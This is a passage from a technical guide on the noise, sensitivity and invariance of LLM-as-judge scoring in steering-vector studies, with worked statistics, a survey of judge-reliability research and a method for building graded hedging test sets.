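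Generation noise is the variation between answers that the same model gives to the same prompt. To measure it, the experimenter samples several answers per prompt at the temperature used in the study and scores each one once. If the scores within a prompt have a variance of 100 and judge noise accounts for 36 of that, the remaining 64 is generation noise, which is a standard deviation of 8 points per completion.

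An experimenter can't take this figure from another study, because it depends on the model and the benchmark. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits judge scores into similar components, found less generation variance for more capable models. Generation variance was also low on the MindEval benchmark, where each generation is a ten-turn therapy session, so random differences between single replies average out.

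If the study uses greedy completions, regenerating an answer returns nearly the same text, so this step measures almost no noise. But the variation still affects the study, because a steering vector can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of the answer, which may happen to contain more or fewer qualifications. In a greedy study, these chance differences look like an effect that varies from prompt to prompt.

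Caching can ruin the measurement, because many services store the reply to a request and return the stored copy when the same request comes again. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned identical cached replies, so the judges appeared to have no noise. Anand noticed because the log recorded an identifier for each response, and the cached copies had repeated identifiers. An experimenter should turn caching off, keep the identifiers, and check for empty replies. Some of Anand's judges, which reason before they answer, used up their token allowance before writing a score, and no error message appeared.

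### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt often gets different scores because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at every step, in an order that depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities when it is processed in a batch than when it is processed alone. When the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model outputs.

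Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that identical requests get different results mainly because the server processes them in batches of varying size. They considered this more important than the common explanation, which is that parallel hardware may finish its calculations in a different order each time. According to the summary in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a given batch can produce the same result on every run, but users don't control which other requests share their batch. The batch size changes with the load on the server (researchers quoted in Willison, 2025). The researchers also released code that makes the results independent of the batch. Someone who runs the judge on their own machines can use it, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't.

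The hardware matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 runtime configurations and describes how rounding errors can make token probabilities differ between configurations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these differences may also affect a model's output at temperatures above 0.

If a judge writes only a number and gives 70 and 80 nearly equal probability, a tiny shift in those probabilities can change the score by 10 points. If the judge writes an explanation first, a change to one early word can lead to a different explanation and then a different score. When the judge writes only a number, the probability-weighted mean is less sensitive to small shifts. Moving a probability of 0.001 from 70 to 80 changes the mean by 0.01 points.

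A judge that gives an answer the same score every time at temperature 0 may be no more accurate than it was at a higher temperature. If it is nearly tied between 70 and 80, a trivial difference between two answers can still produce a 10-point gap, even though the measured judge noise is zero. The experimenter will see this error when scoring newly generated answers, but will count it as generation noise.

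### How much judges vary in practice

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistently two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same answers. Each of the 29 tasks had two good answers. At temperature 1, each judge compared the two answers 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair.

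Most of these flips came from a minority of tasks. GPT-4o-mini had a median flip rate of 4% and no flips on eight tasks, while GPT-4.1-mini had a median of 6% and no flips on ten. But each judge had eight tasks with a rate above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. An experimenter who rescores only five answers could easily pick five stable ones and underestimate the noise.

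The flip rate also includes the effect of any position bias in the judge. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from call to call, so a judge that favoured whichever answer came first would flip even if it made no random errors. At temperature 0, with ten comparisons per pair, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the rounding and batching effects described above, but if the order was still random, position bias could explain some of them.

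The separate scores avoid this problem and are closer to what a rubric judge does. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on the scale from 1 to 10, equivalent to about 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The noise could be larger in the middle of the scale, because these answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for higher scores.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, found nearly as much variation at temperature 0. The judge, GPT-4o mini with a fixed random seed, scored 200 items per task ten times each. The standard deviation of an item's ten scores averaged 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 (4.3 to 5.4 points out of 100), depending on the quality being judged.

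Averaging over the 200 items reduced the noise but left enough to matter for a small effect. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.9 to 2.1 points wide when converted to a 100-point scale. Dalerci and colleagues describe this as comparable to the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. In their results, the 39 models' scores span 21, 32 and 34 points on the three tasks, so neighbours are 0.6 to 0.9 points apart on average. This comparison is approximate because the task scores also include measures that don't use a judge. The researchers recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers. The +1 in the invented hedging study is also about the size of these intervals.

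A judge with low noise can still give wrong scores. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests at temperature 0 with caching off, the most repeatable judge was Qwen 3 8B, which also had the strongest position bias. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct verdicts, its agreement with those verdicts was the third lowest of 21 judges (0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Repeated scoring cannot reveal a low slope λ or a shift b.

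### Standard error of measurement, intraclass correlation and smallest detectable change

One measure of repeatability in test theory is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the standard deviation of the scores one text would get if it were scored many times. For a rubric judge, the SEM is the judge noise, which is 6 points in the invented study and about 0.60 points for Yagubyan's judges.

The smallest detectable change is the difference that two single scores must exceed before judge noise becomes an unlikely explanation:

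smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula includes √2 because both scores contain noise, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of one score. It includes 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With an SEM of 6, the result is 1.96 × √2 × 6 = 16.6 points, so if the judge scores the same answer twice, the scores will differ by more than that only about one time in twenty. Anand uses the same formula for the difference between two systems, with the standard error of each system's average in place of the SEM. For Yagubyan's judges, the formula gives 1.7 points out of 10. Yagubyan's margin of ±1.2 is for a single score, not a difference between two.

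The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the noise with the differences between texts. Li and colleagues used it for agreement between raters, and repeated scores from one judge can take the place of the raters:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + SEM²)

Like the coefficient in Zhu's simulation, the ICC depends heavily on which texts the experimenter chooses. Suppose the judge with 6 points of noise scores a varied collection of texts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The ICC is 900 / (900 + 36) = 0.96, and two rounds of scoring will also correlate at about 0.96. If the same judge scores answers from a single model, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the ICC falls to 25 / (25 + 36) = 0.41. The smallest detectable change is 16.6 points in both cases, because the noise is still 6 points. A correlation of 0.96 shows that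 the judge can reliably tell very different texts apart, but a 10-point difference between two similar answers could still easily be noise.

The same reasoning applies to Yagubyan's ICCs, which were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the usual conventions the first is poor to moderate, but Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which lowers the ICC. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, an SEM of 0.60 would give an ICC of 4 / (4 + 0.36) = 0.92. For a study of small effects, the SEM in points is more useful than either coefficient.

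Averaging repeated scores reduces the SEM. With 50 scores per answer, it falls from 0.60 to 0.60 / √50 = 0.085 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.12. Noise alone would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.1 points between the two answers to a task. The gaps Yagubyan reports are larger, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. This casts doubt on Yagubyan's conclusion that the judges picked winners in direct comparisons despite little evidence of a difference in quality. Yagubyan's significance test found that neither set of 29 answers scored higher overall, which does not mean that the two answers to each task were equal.

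### Rewording the judge prompt

Zhu recommends rephrasing the prompt to find out whether the result depends on the experimenter's wording, since repeating the same prompt cannot show this. Rephrasing works even for a judge that always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

Yagubyan tried this on ten of the tasks, with 20 comparisons for each judge, task and prompt. The second prompt asked for the same decision in different words, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and because the majority over 20 comparisons can change by chance when a judge is almost evenly split between two answers.

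Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They then fitted a model from educational testing, which assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ that doesn't depend on the prompt. The probability that a text scores at least k is

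P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, and α measures how sharply that probability rises around that point. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values.

Choi and colleagues calculate two measures from this model. For prompt consistency, C_V, they take the variance in hidden quality among texts that received the same score and average it over all the scores for each of the four versions of the prompt. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean, and they accept values up to 0.1. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates, and they accept values of 0.7 or more.

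None of the seven judges met both limits on every criterion. GPT-4o met both comfortably for the relevance of summaries (C_V 0.05, ρ 0.92), but its C_V was 0.52 for how engaging a chat reply was. The judges were most sensitive to wording when they rated images. On that task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had C_V values of 1.00 to 1.32, although its ρ was 0.92 or higher.

More detailed instructions often lowered C_V. For ratings of how natural a chat reply sounded, GPT-4o's C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But adding the request for reasoning to the detailed prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's C_V on all five chat criteria, in one case from 0.21 to 0.47. Each C_V is imprecise because it comes from only four versions of a prompt.

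Neither measure shows whether wording could distort a steering result. If a new wording raised every score by exactly one grade, the same texts would still share a score and C_V would be 0. Marginal reliability has the same weakness as the ICC, since it falls when the texts are similar. Zhu therefore criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a ρ below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge.

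A steering study can test more directly whether the judge prompt's wording matters. The experimenter can write five versions of the prompt with the same criteria and anchors, score all 200 answers with each, and compare the average differences between steered and unsteered scores. A wording that raises all scores equally does no harm because it leaves this difference unchanged. If the five differences were +1.0, +2.1, +0.4, −0.3 and +1.8 points, their standard deviation would be 1.0. Generation noise cannot contribute to this spread because all five versions score the same answers. Judge noise alone would produce a standard deviation of √(2 × 36) / √100 = 0.85 points, so these results would give little sign that wording matters. A standard deviation of 3 points would show that the result depends on the phrasing.

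### From one score to the average difference

In the invented study, each prompt has one unsteered and one steered answer, and the judge scores each answer once. The difference between the two scores contains generation noise from two answers and judge noise from two calls. The vector's effect also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

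| Source | Standard deviation | Variance of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Effect differs between prompts | 5 | 25 |
| Generation noise in two answers | 8 each | 2 × 64 = 128 |
| Judge noise in two calls | 6 each | 2 × 36 = 72 |
| Total | 15 | 225 |

The standard error of the average over 100 prompts is 15 / √100 = 1.5 points. The 95% interval around the observed +1 therefore runs from about −1.9 to +3.9, which is wider than the interval calculated earlier from an assumed standard deviation of 10.

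Some prompts call for more hedging than others, but this doesn't add to the total variance because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If the experimenter used different prompts for the two sets, and the prompts' typical scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance would rise from 225 to 225 + 2 × 400 = 1,025 and the standard error from 1.5 points to 3.2.

Judge noise makes up about a third of the variance in the invented study. Eliminating it by scoring every answer many times would reduce the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.24 points, so the breakdown helps the experimenter decide whether to pay for more judge calls or more prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and likewise found that noise in the models' predictions usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Its measurements include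 benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the proportions may differ for rubric scores.

The experimenter can't use unsteered answers to measure how much the effect varies between prompts. That variance has to be estimated after the study by subtracting the known noise from the observed variance, which here gives 225 − 128 − 72 = 25. This assumes that steered answers are as noisy as unsteered ones. If steering makes the model's output more erratic, the estimate will be too high because it includes the extra noise. The experimenter can check for this by regenerating and rescoring some of the steered answers.

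Before steering anything, the experimenter can test the noise estimates by running the full comparison on two sets of unsteered answers. Anand included such a check, called a null arm, by generating two extra sets of answers from each of twelve systems with unchanged settings. In the hedging study, the paired differences in a null arm should have a standard deviation of about √(128 + 72) = 14.1 points. Their average over 100 prompts should fall within 2.8 points of zero about 95% of the time. A much larger standard deviation would mean the experimenter has underestimated the noise or missed a source of it.

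An average far from zero would suggest that the two sets differ in something other than steering, such as the date of scoring. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models unannounced. If the judge scored all the unsteered answers one week and all the steered answers the next, an update could look like an effect of the vector. Scoring both sets in the same session, in random order, prevents this.

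## Testing whether the judge notices known changes

Repeated scoring and null arms measure the noise in a judge's scores, but they can't measure the response slope λ because the behaviour in them stays the same. To measure λ, the experimenter has to give the judge texts in which the behaviour has been changed by a known amount.

### Two kinds of edit

A full test measures both invariance and sensitivity. It needs neutral edits, which change the wording but not the judged behaviour, and real edits, which change the behaviour, ideally by altering as little text as possible.

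Whether an edit is neutral depends on what the judge is scoring. Making a casual answer formal is neutral if the judge scores hedging, but not if it scores formality. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is neutral, since replacing "some" with "all" makes a claim much broader, while a complete paraphrase may leave the claim unchanged. If a language model decides which edits are neutral, it may overlook the same changes as the judge, and the test could miss the failure it was meant to find. Chen and colleagues therefore had people decide.

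### What seven judges detected

The judges had to tell whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A model from one family wrote each edit and was told to change one thing and keep the length within 10% of the original. A model from a second family checked that the facts and style had stayed the same. Three people then read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept an edit only if most of the readers agreed that it had the intended effect. That left 246 of 288 real edits and 96 of 190 neutral ones. Nearly all the discarded neutral edits had made the sentence longer, and the readers disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim.

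Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off and counted how often each kind of edit changed the verdict. The examples in this table are invented:

| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some pipes" becomes "all pipes" | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring domain | "in pipes" becomes "in pipes and boilers" | 44.5% |
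| Remove a condition | "in dry air" disappears | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a rule | "reduced rust" becomes "reduces rust" | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | "steel pipes" becomes "metal pipes" | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | "reduces" becomes "markedly reduces" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses (neutral) | "In dry air, it works" becomes "It works in dry air" | 8.4% |
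| Make the style more formal (neutral) | "gets rid of" becomes "eliminates" | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting (neutral) | a sentence becomes a bullet point | 2.9% |

Across all these edits, average invariance was 94.5% and average sensitivity was 31.9%, as quoted earlier. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after only 56.1% of the real edits.

The lowest figure is the most relevant to the invented hedging study. Removing a hedge changed 21.0% of verdicts, but neutral edits changed 5.5%, so the missing hedge accounts for only about 15 percentage points. Human readers noticed the change more reliably. Most of them saw it in 48 of the 58 hedge removals, and the 21.0% covers only those 48.

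Chen and colleagues divide the real edits into those that make a claim cover more and those that make it sound more certain. The judges detected 38.3% of the first kind and 26.2% of the second. All seven judges detected the first kind more often, although for one of them the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had predicted this gap before running the experiment, because removing a hedge or a condition leaves no visible trace in the sentence. The detailed results fit that explanation badly, since the judges detected a removed condition more often than an added intensifier, even though only the intensifier is visible in the edited sentence. Whatever the cause, a slope measured with one kind of hedging edit may not hold for another.

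### Why sensitivity has to be compared at equal invariance

A judge can detect more real edits by changing its verdict more often. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit detects 100% of the real ones, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish them from neutral edits. Lowering the cut-off so that smaller differences in grade count has a milder version of the same effect, since it raises the number of changed verdicts for both real and neutral edits.

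Subtracting the rate for neutral edits can change which judge looks more sensitive. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano changed its verdict after 44.7% of the real edits and 9.4% of the neutral ones, a difference of 35.3 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its verdict after fewer real edits (40.8%) but also fewer neutral ones (3.2%), which gives a larger difference of 37.6 points. With only 96 neutral edits, however, the two judges are too close to rank.

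To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge at which at least 90% of its verdicts survived the neutral edits. This worked even for commercial models with no adjustable threshold, because they asked each judge for a grade and applied the cut-off themselves. The matching is approximate, since a judge that uses few distinct grades allows few possible cut-offs. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest sensitivity, 9.3%, at an invariance of 97.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 56.1% at an invariance of 91.7%. A stricter cut-off would have lowered Haiku's sensitivity, so the gap at equal invariance is probably smaller.

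Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace the pair of figures. Subtracting the reaction rate for neutral edits from the rate for real edits gives zero both to a judge that never changes its verdict and to one that always does. This difference has the same form as Schultzberg's slope for yes/no judges, TP + TN − 1. But it hides how high each rate is, so a judge that reacts to 60% of real edits and 50% of neutral ones gets the same 10 points as one that reacts to 12% and 2%.

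A steep slope on a 0 to 100 scale is no advantage if the noise is larger in the same proportion, as it is when someone multiplies all the scores by a constant. The experimenter should therefore report the slope together with the noise and the average change in score after neutral edits.

### How far these results carry

The experiment covers overclaiming in single English sentences, each shown with its evidence. A steering study scores whole answers for a behaviour such as warmth or hedging. One changed word is a much smaller part of a whole answer, but the steering vector may change many words. So the 21.0% is a warning about hedges, and an experimenter can't use it as the λ of a judge in another study.

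Averaging many grades would also pick up some of the smaller grade changes that the cut-off hides. But some of the variation in grades is not caused by the text. At temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. Its verdicts still stayed the same after 91.7% of the neutral edits, so these fluctuations rarely crossed the cut-off.

Some statements in Chen and colleagues' paper go beyond its data. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that asking models for accuracy made their summaries of research overgeneralise more. According to the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper, demanding accuracy pushes the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, which would explain that result. But in the section on this experiment, the researchers state that they measured neither effect. They also describe running ensembles of judges as an additional test, but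 their list of omissions includes the ensembles as not yet run. Neither problem affects the figures for the seven judges.

Chen and colleagues also make too broad a claim when they say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether judges respond to changes that matter. Dev and colleagues describe FBI, a 2024 benchmark in which Doddapaneni and colleagues damaged the facts, reasoning or coherence of answers and found that judges often failed to detect the loss of quality. Dev and colleagues' own harness contains both neutral edits and edits that should reverse the score. Chen and colleagues' contribution is the combination of very small edits, human decisions about their effect and a comparison at similar invariance.

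### Larger changes: typos, negations and reversed labels

Most other tests make changes much bigger than the one a subtle steering effect would produce. Some still have a design worth copying.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, add noise to a model's input in rising doses and test whether its performance falls. For text, they dropped words, swapped letters and inserted typing errors, with a probability that grew with the dose. GPT-5-mini classified the sentiment of the damaged texts five times at each dose. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

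performance = β₀ + β₁ × dose + error

They call a task sensitive if β₁ is significantly below zero in a one-sided test. All four text datasets met this criterion. Their slopes ranged from −0.21 for IMDB film reviews to −0.42 for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Because dose runs from 0 to 1, these slopes correspond to accuracy losses of about 21 and 42 percentage points at full dose. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers in data tables, performance fell significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks.

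Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a flat response to noise as a warning that the model may be using memorised associations or weak cues. A simpler explanation may be that a model already close to guessing can't get much worse. Without noise, median accuracy was 61.8% on the insensitive tasks and 69.1% on the sensitive ones. That would fit either explanation, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so there may be no difference.

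Typing errors are the wrong kind of noise for testing a hedging judge because they don't make an answer more or less hedged. A judge whose hedging scores fell with each dose of typos would be failing on invariance. Replacing the typos with doses of hedging would let the same procedure measure λ. The significance test would still be too weak a criterion, since a judge with λ = 0.1 would pass it if the experimenter scored enough texts.

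In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu also vary the dose, in this case the share of sentences affected, but their changes damage the content. They took answers to questions from two rubric-based benchmarks, HealthBench for medical conversations and WildBench for general requests. They then reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others at random, or added irrelevant ones. Reversing meanings lowered scores steeply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If these slopes give the loss on a 0-to-1 scale when every sentence is reversed, reversing one sentence in ten would lower the score by about 4 to 6 points out of 100. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Lowering the score by even 25% often required changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

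A judge may ignore irrelevant sentences because it can't detect them, or because the rubric gives it no reason to deduct points, so Sharma and colleagues present their method partly as a check on what a rubric covers. Likewise, if the judge in the hedging study doesn't react to an extra "probably", the first thing to check is the rubric's wording. But reversing a sentence is a far greater change than adding "probably", so a steep slope for reversed sentences is little evidence that the judge will detect the extra word.

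In the Judge Reliability Harness, Dev and colleagues rewrite an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric or earns the opposite label, while keeping its topic and structure. These changes should be easy to detect, but on average their four judges gave the expected verdict for only 50% of the rewrites on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, and 63% on HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harmful content. These averages are rough because each benchmark had only about ten rewritten answers. Some of the failures may also come from the rewriting, which was done with GPT-4o mini and checked with Gemini 3 Pro.

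Dev and colleagues' figures are also hard to convert into sensitivity or invariance as defined here, because they measure how often the judge's score matched the expected score for the edited text. A judge that already disagreed with the expected score before a neutral edit would fail the test even if its score didn't change. After changes to spacing and indentation, judges matched the expected score for only 35% to 52.5% of student essays, depending on the change. To find out how much of the mismatch the formatting caused, one would need to subtract each judge's score for the original essay from its score for the edited one.

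One of their tests comes closer to a subtle effect. They inserted 16 violations into long transcripts of AI agents at work, and a person corrected 14 of the transcripts before the judges saw them. Three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. These results are respectable, but a yes/no judgement of whether a violation occurred can't show how a score responds to slightly more or less of a behaviour.

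Reversing the rubric is an even cruder test, and some judges fail it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 medical conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In the hedging study, the experimenter could ask the judge to score the share of claims without a qualification. An answer that scored 20 on the original rubric should now score about 80. If it still scores about 20, the judge is probably scoring something other than what the rubric describes, and testing it with smaller changes would be pointless.

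*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, combines neutral edits, damaging edits and repeated scoring of the originals. On 250 conversations scored from 1 to 10, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected the most damaging edits (68.9%), but its score also moved by more than one point after 12.2% of the neutral edits. Gemma 3 4B detected 53.0% of the damaging edits, and its score moved that much after 2.4% of the neutral ones. The detection rates may be too high because any decrease in score, even a random one, counted as detecting damage, whereas a neutral edit counted against the judge only if it moved the score by more than one point.

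In the same experiments, the detection rate depended on which model wrote the edits. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Luna judged about 96% of the original answers correctly. It detected 54.9% of the damaged answers when one model wrote the damage and 41.1% when another did. Across all the judges and datasets, switching the writer changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, but changed the rate of reactions to neutral edits by only 0.5 points. A slope therefore applies only to the set of edits used to measure it, so those edits should resemble the changes the steering vector makes to the answers.

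### Building a graded test set

A graded test set consists of texts that differ by known steps in the behaviour being scored. For the hedging study, the experimenter can build one from 50 unsteered answers.

**All versions of a text should come from the same answer.** If the experimenter asked a model for one cautious answer and one confident one, the two answers would also differ in content, structure and tone, and the judge could tell them apart without detecting the hedging. The original answers should resemble those in the study, including in how hedged they are, because the slope may change along the scale. In this example, each original answer contains 20 factual claims, 4 of them qualified, so it starts at 20 on the rubric that scores the percentage of qualified claims.

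**The experimenter chooses the steps in units of the behaviour.** With 20 claims in each answer, each additional qualified claim adds 5 points. The experimenter writes versions with 1, 2, 4 and 8 more qualified claims, for real changes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 points. Each version keeps the previous version's qualifications and adds new ones. If the answers had only 10 claims, each qualification would add 10 points, but the experimenter could get an average step of 5 by editing half of the answers.

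Automatic edits take less work, but they often control the wrong quantity. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, has a severity setting that determines, for example, the fraction of sentences cut from the end of an answer. Researchers then know exactly how much text was deleted but not how much the hedging changed, because the last fifth of an answer may contain all of its caveats or none.

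Most of the effort should go into versions whose change is close to the expected effect. If the experimenter expects the vector to add about 5 points of hedging, the 5-point version matters most, and a 2.5-point version would also be useful. The version with the largest change mainly shows that the rubric and the software work. If the vector could also reduce hedging, the set needs versions with fewer qualifications, since the slope may differ in that direction.

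**The length should stay constant.** Adding "probably" to eight sentences makes an answer eight words longer, and the judge may respond to the length. Often a substitution avoids the problem, as when "will hold" becomes "should hold". Otherwise the experimenter can cut a word elsewhere that carries no claim. An exact match isn't always possible. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the change in length, which was the main reason they threw out 24.2% of the candidate pairs before any person read them. The real edits they used typically changed the length by about 5%, but the figure was 13% for edits that removed a condition.

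For each graded version, the experimenter also makes a neutral version, with the same number of edits in the same places but no change to the hedging. The average change in the neutral versions' scores estimates how much the judge reacts to rewording itself. Models are unreliable at writing neutral versions. When asked to lengthen sentences without changing the claim, Chen and colleagues' generator kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67.4% of the 46 such edits in the first batch, most readers saw a change in meaning. Rewriting the instructions three times did not fix the problem, but a program that rejected any edit containing a listed phrase reduced the figure to 10.9%. A similar program could check the neutral versions for hedging words like "may", "likely" and "probably".

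**People should confirm the order.** At least three readers who don't know how the experimenter made the texts should see pairs of versions in random order and say which is more hedged, or that they are equal. Since one altered claim among 20 is easy to overlook, readers can look at the altered sentence and its neighbours instead of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, which makes disagreements easier to resolve. The experimenter drops pairs on which most readers disagree with the intended order, and reports how many there were. The readers confirm only the direction of each step, and the experimenter measures its size by counting claims.

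Neutral versions need the same check. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science students rated 500 pairs of reworded and original answers on a scale where 3 meant equivalent. The paper reports the share of ratings at 2 or below as well as the average, which is sensible because the average can also be 3 when edits improve some answers and damage others.

A model should not decide which texts stay in the test set. An early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline accepted a real edit only if a checking model judged that it had strengthened the claim. The researchers had verified 12 edits that made a claim sound more certain, and the model rejected all of them, each time recognising the change but judging that it didn't matter. Filtering this way leaves only changes that are easy for models to judge, so a judge tested on them will look better than it is. The Judge Reliability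 Harness may have this problem in its graded essays, because it generates an essay for each grade from 1 to 6 and tries again if a validator model doesn't confirm the grade. The judges matched the intended grade for 68% of these essays, a higher rate than in any of the other tests on student essays.

The judge scores the versions under the same conditions as in the study. It sees one text at a time, with the same prompt, scale, temperature and method of extracting the score, and the versions are mixed at random with the real answers. If it saw two versions side by side, it could find the altered sentence by comparing them, which it can't do in the study.

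### The response near zero

Suppose the judge scores every version of the 50 answers, and the experimenter subtracts the score of the original from the score of each version. The averages in this table are invented:

| Real change | Judged change | Slope from the original | Slope since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 / 10 = 0.50 | (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.80 |
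| 20 | 11 | 11 / 20 = 0.55 | (11 − 5) / 10 = 0.60 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 / 40 = 0.60 | (24 − 11) / 20 = 0.65 |

The judge reports three-fifths of a 40-point change but only one-fifth of a 5-point change. The last column shows that it barely responds to the first additional qualification and responds strongly to the second, after which its response settles at about 0.6. This pattern could occur if the judge gives the same round number until the difference becomes obvious.

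A single slope for the whole table would hide the problem. The best-fitting straight line through zero has a slope of 0.58, so a judged change of +1 would imply a real change of 1 / 0.58 = 1.7 points. In the table, a judged change of +1 corresponds to a real change of about 5 points, about three times as much.

Correlations would hide it too. With the originals included as a change of zero, the correlation between real and judged changes is 0.997, and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order, is exactly 1. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) uses a rank correlation to test whether a judge's scores fall steadily as images of power lines get worse. Rank correlation is a good test of whether the judge gets the order right, but it doesn't measure the slope.

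This is why passing a test on large changes doesn't establish a judge's resolution, the smallest real change it reliably detects. The judge in the example would easily pass a test on strongly and weakly hedged answers, and would also pass the reversed-rubric test, because neither covers the part of the scale where it fails. Failing a test on large changes is much more informative than passing one, because a judge that misses a 40-point change is unlikely to detect a 5-point change.

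Measuring the slope near zero takes more scoring than measuring it elsewhere. With the 6 points of judge noise from the invented study, one score per version and 50 answers, the average difference has a standard error of √(2 × 36 / 50) = 1.2 points. Dividing by the step size gives the standard error of the slope, which is a negligible 1.2 / 40 = 0.03 at the 40-point step but 1.2 / 5 = 0.24 at the 5-point step. At the 5-point step, the 95% interval around 0.20 would run from about −0.27 to 0.67, so the experimenter would learn almost nothing. Ten scores per version reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.38 points and the interval to about 0.05 to 0.35. These calculations include only judge noise. If the judge reacts to the same kind of edit in some answers but not in others, the intervals will be wider, and narrowing them will require more answers.

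Resolution depends on how much scoring is done as well as on the slope. With one score per version, a judged change has to exceed 1.96 × 1.2 = 2.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The 5-point real change would be detected in only about one run in eight, and the 10-point change nearly always. With ten scores per version, the 5-point change would be detected in about three runs in four. Anyone who reports a resolution should therefore state how many texts and scores it assumes.

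The neutral versions can change how the result should be interpreted. If the neutral version of the smallest step raised the score by 0.8 points, only 0.2 of the judge's 1-point increase would be a response to hedging, and the slope would be 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. More scoring would confirm the 1-point increase, but it wouldn't show that the judge can detect hedging.

If the slope is too low where it matters, the experimenter can revise the rubric, use the probability-weighted mean or try another judge, then score the graded set again. It helps to keep half of the answers aside for a final measurement. When five rubrics are compared on 25 answers, the best one's lead will be partly luck, and scoring the answers kept aside shows how much.

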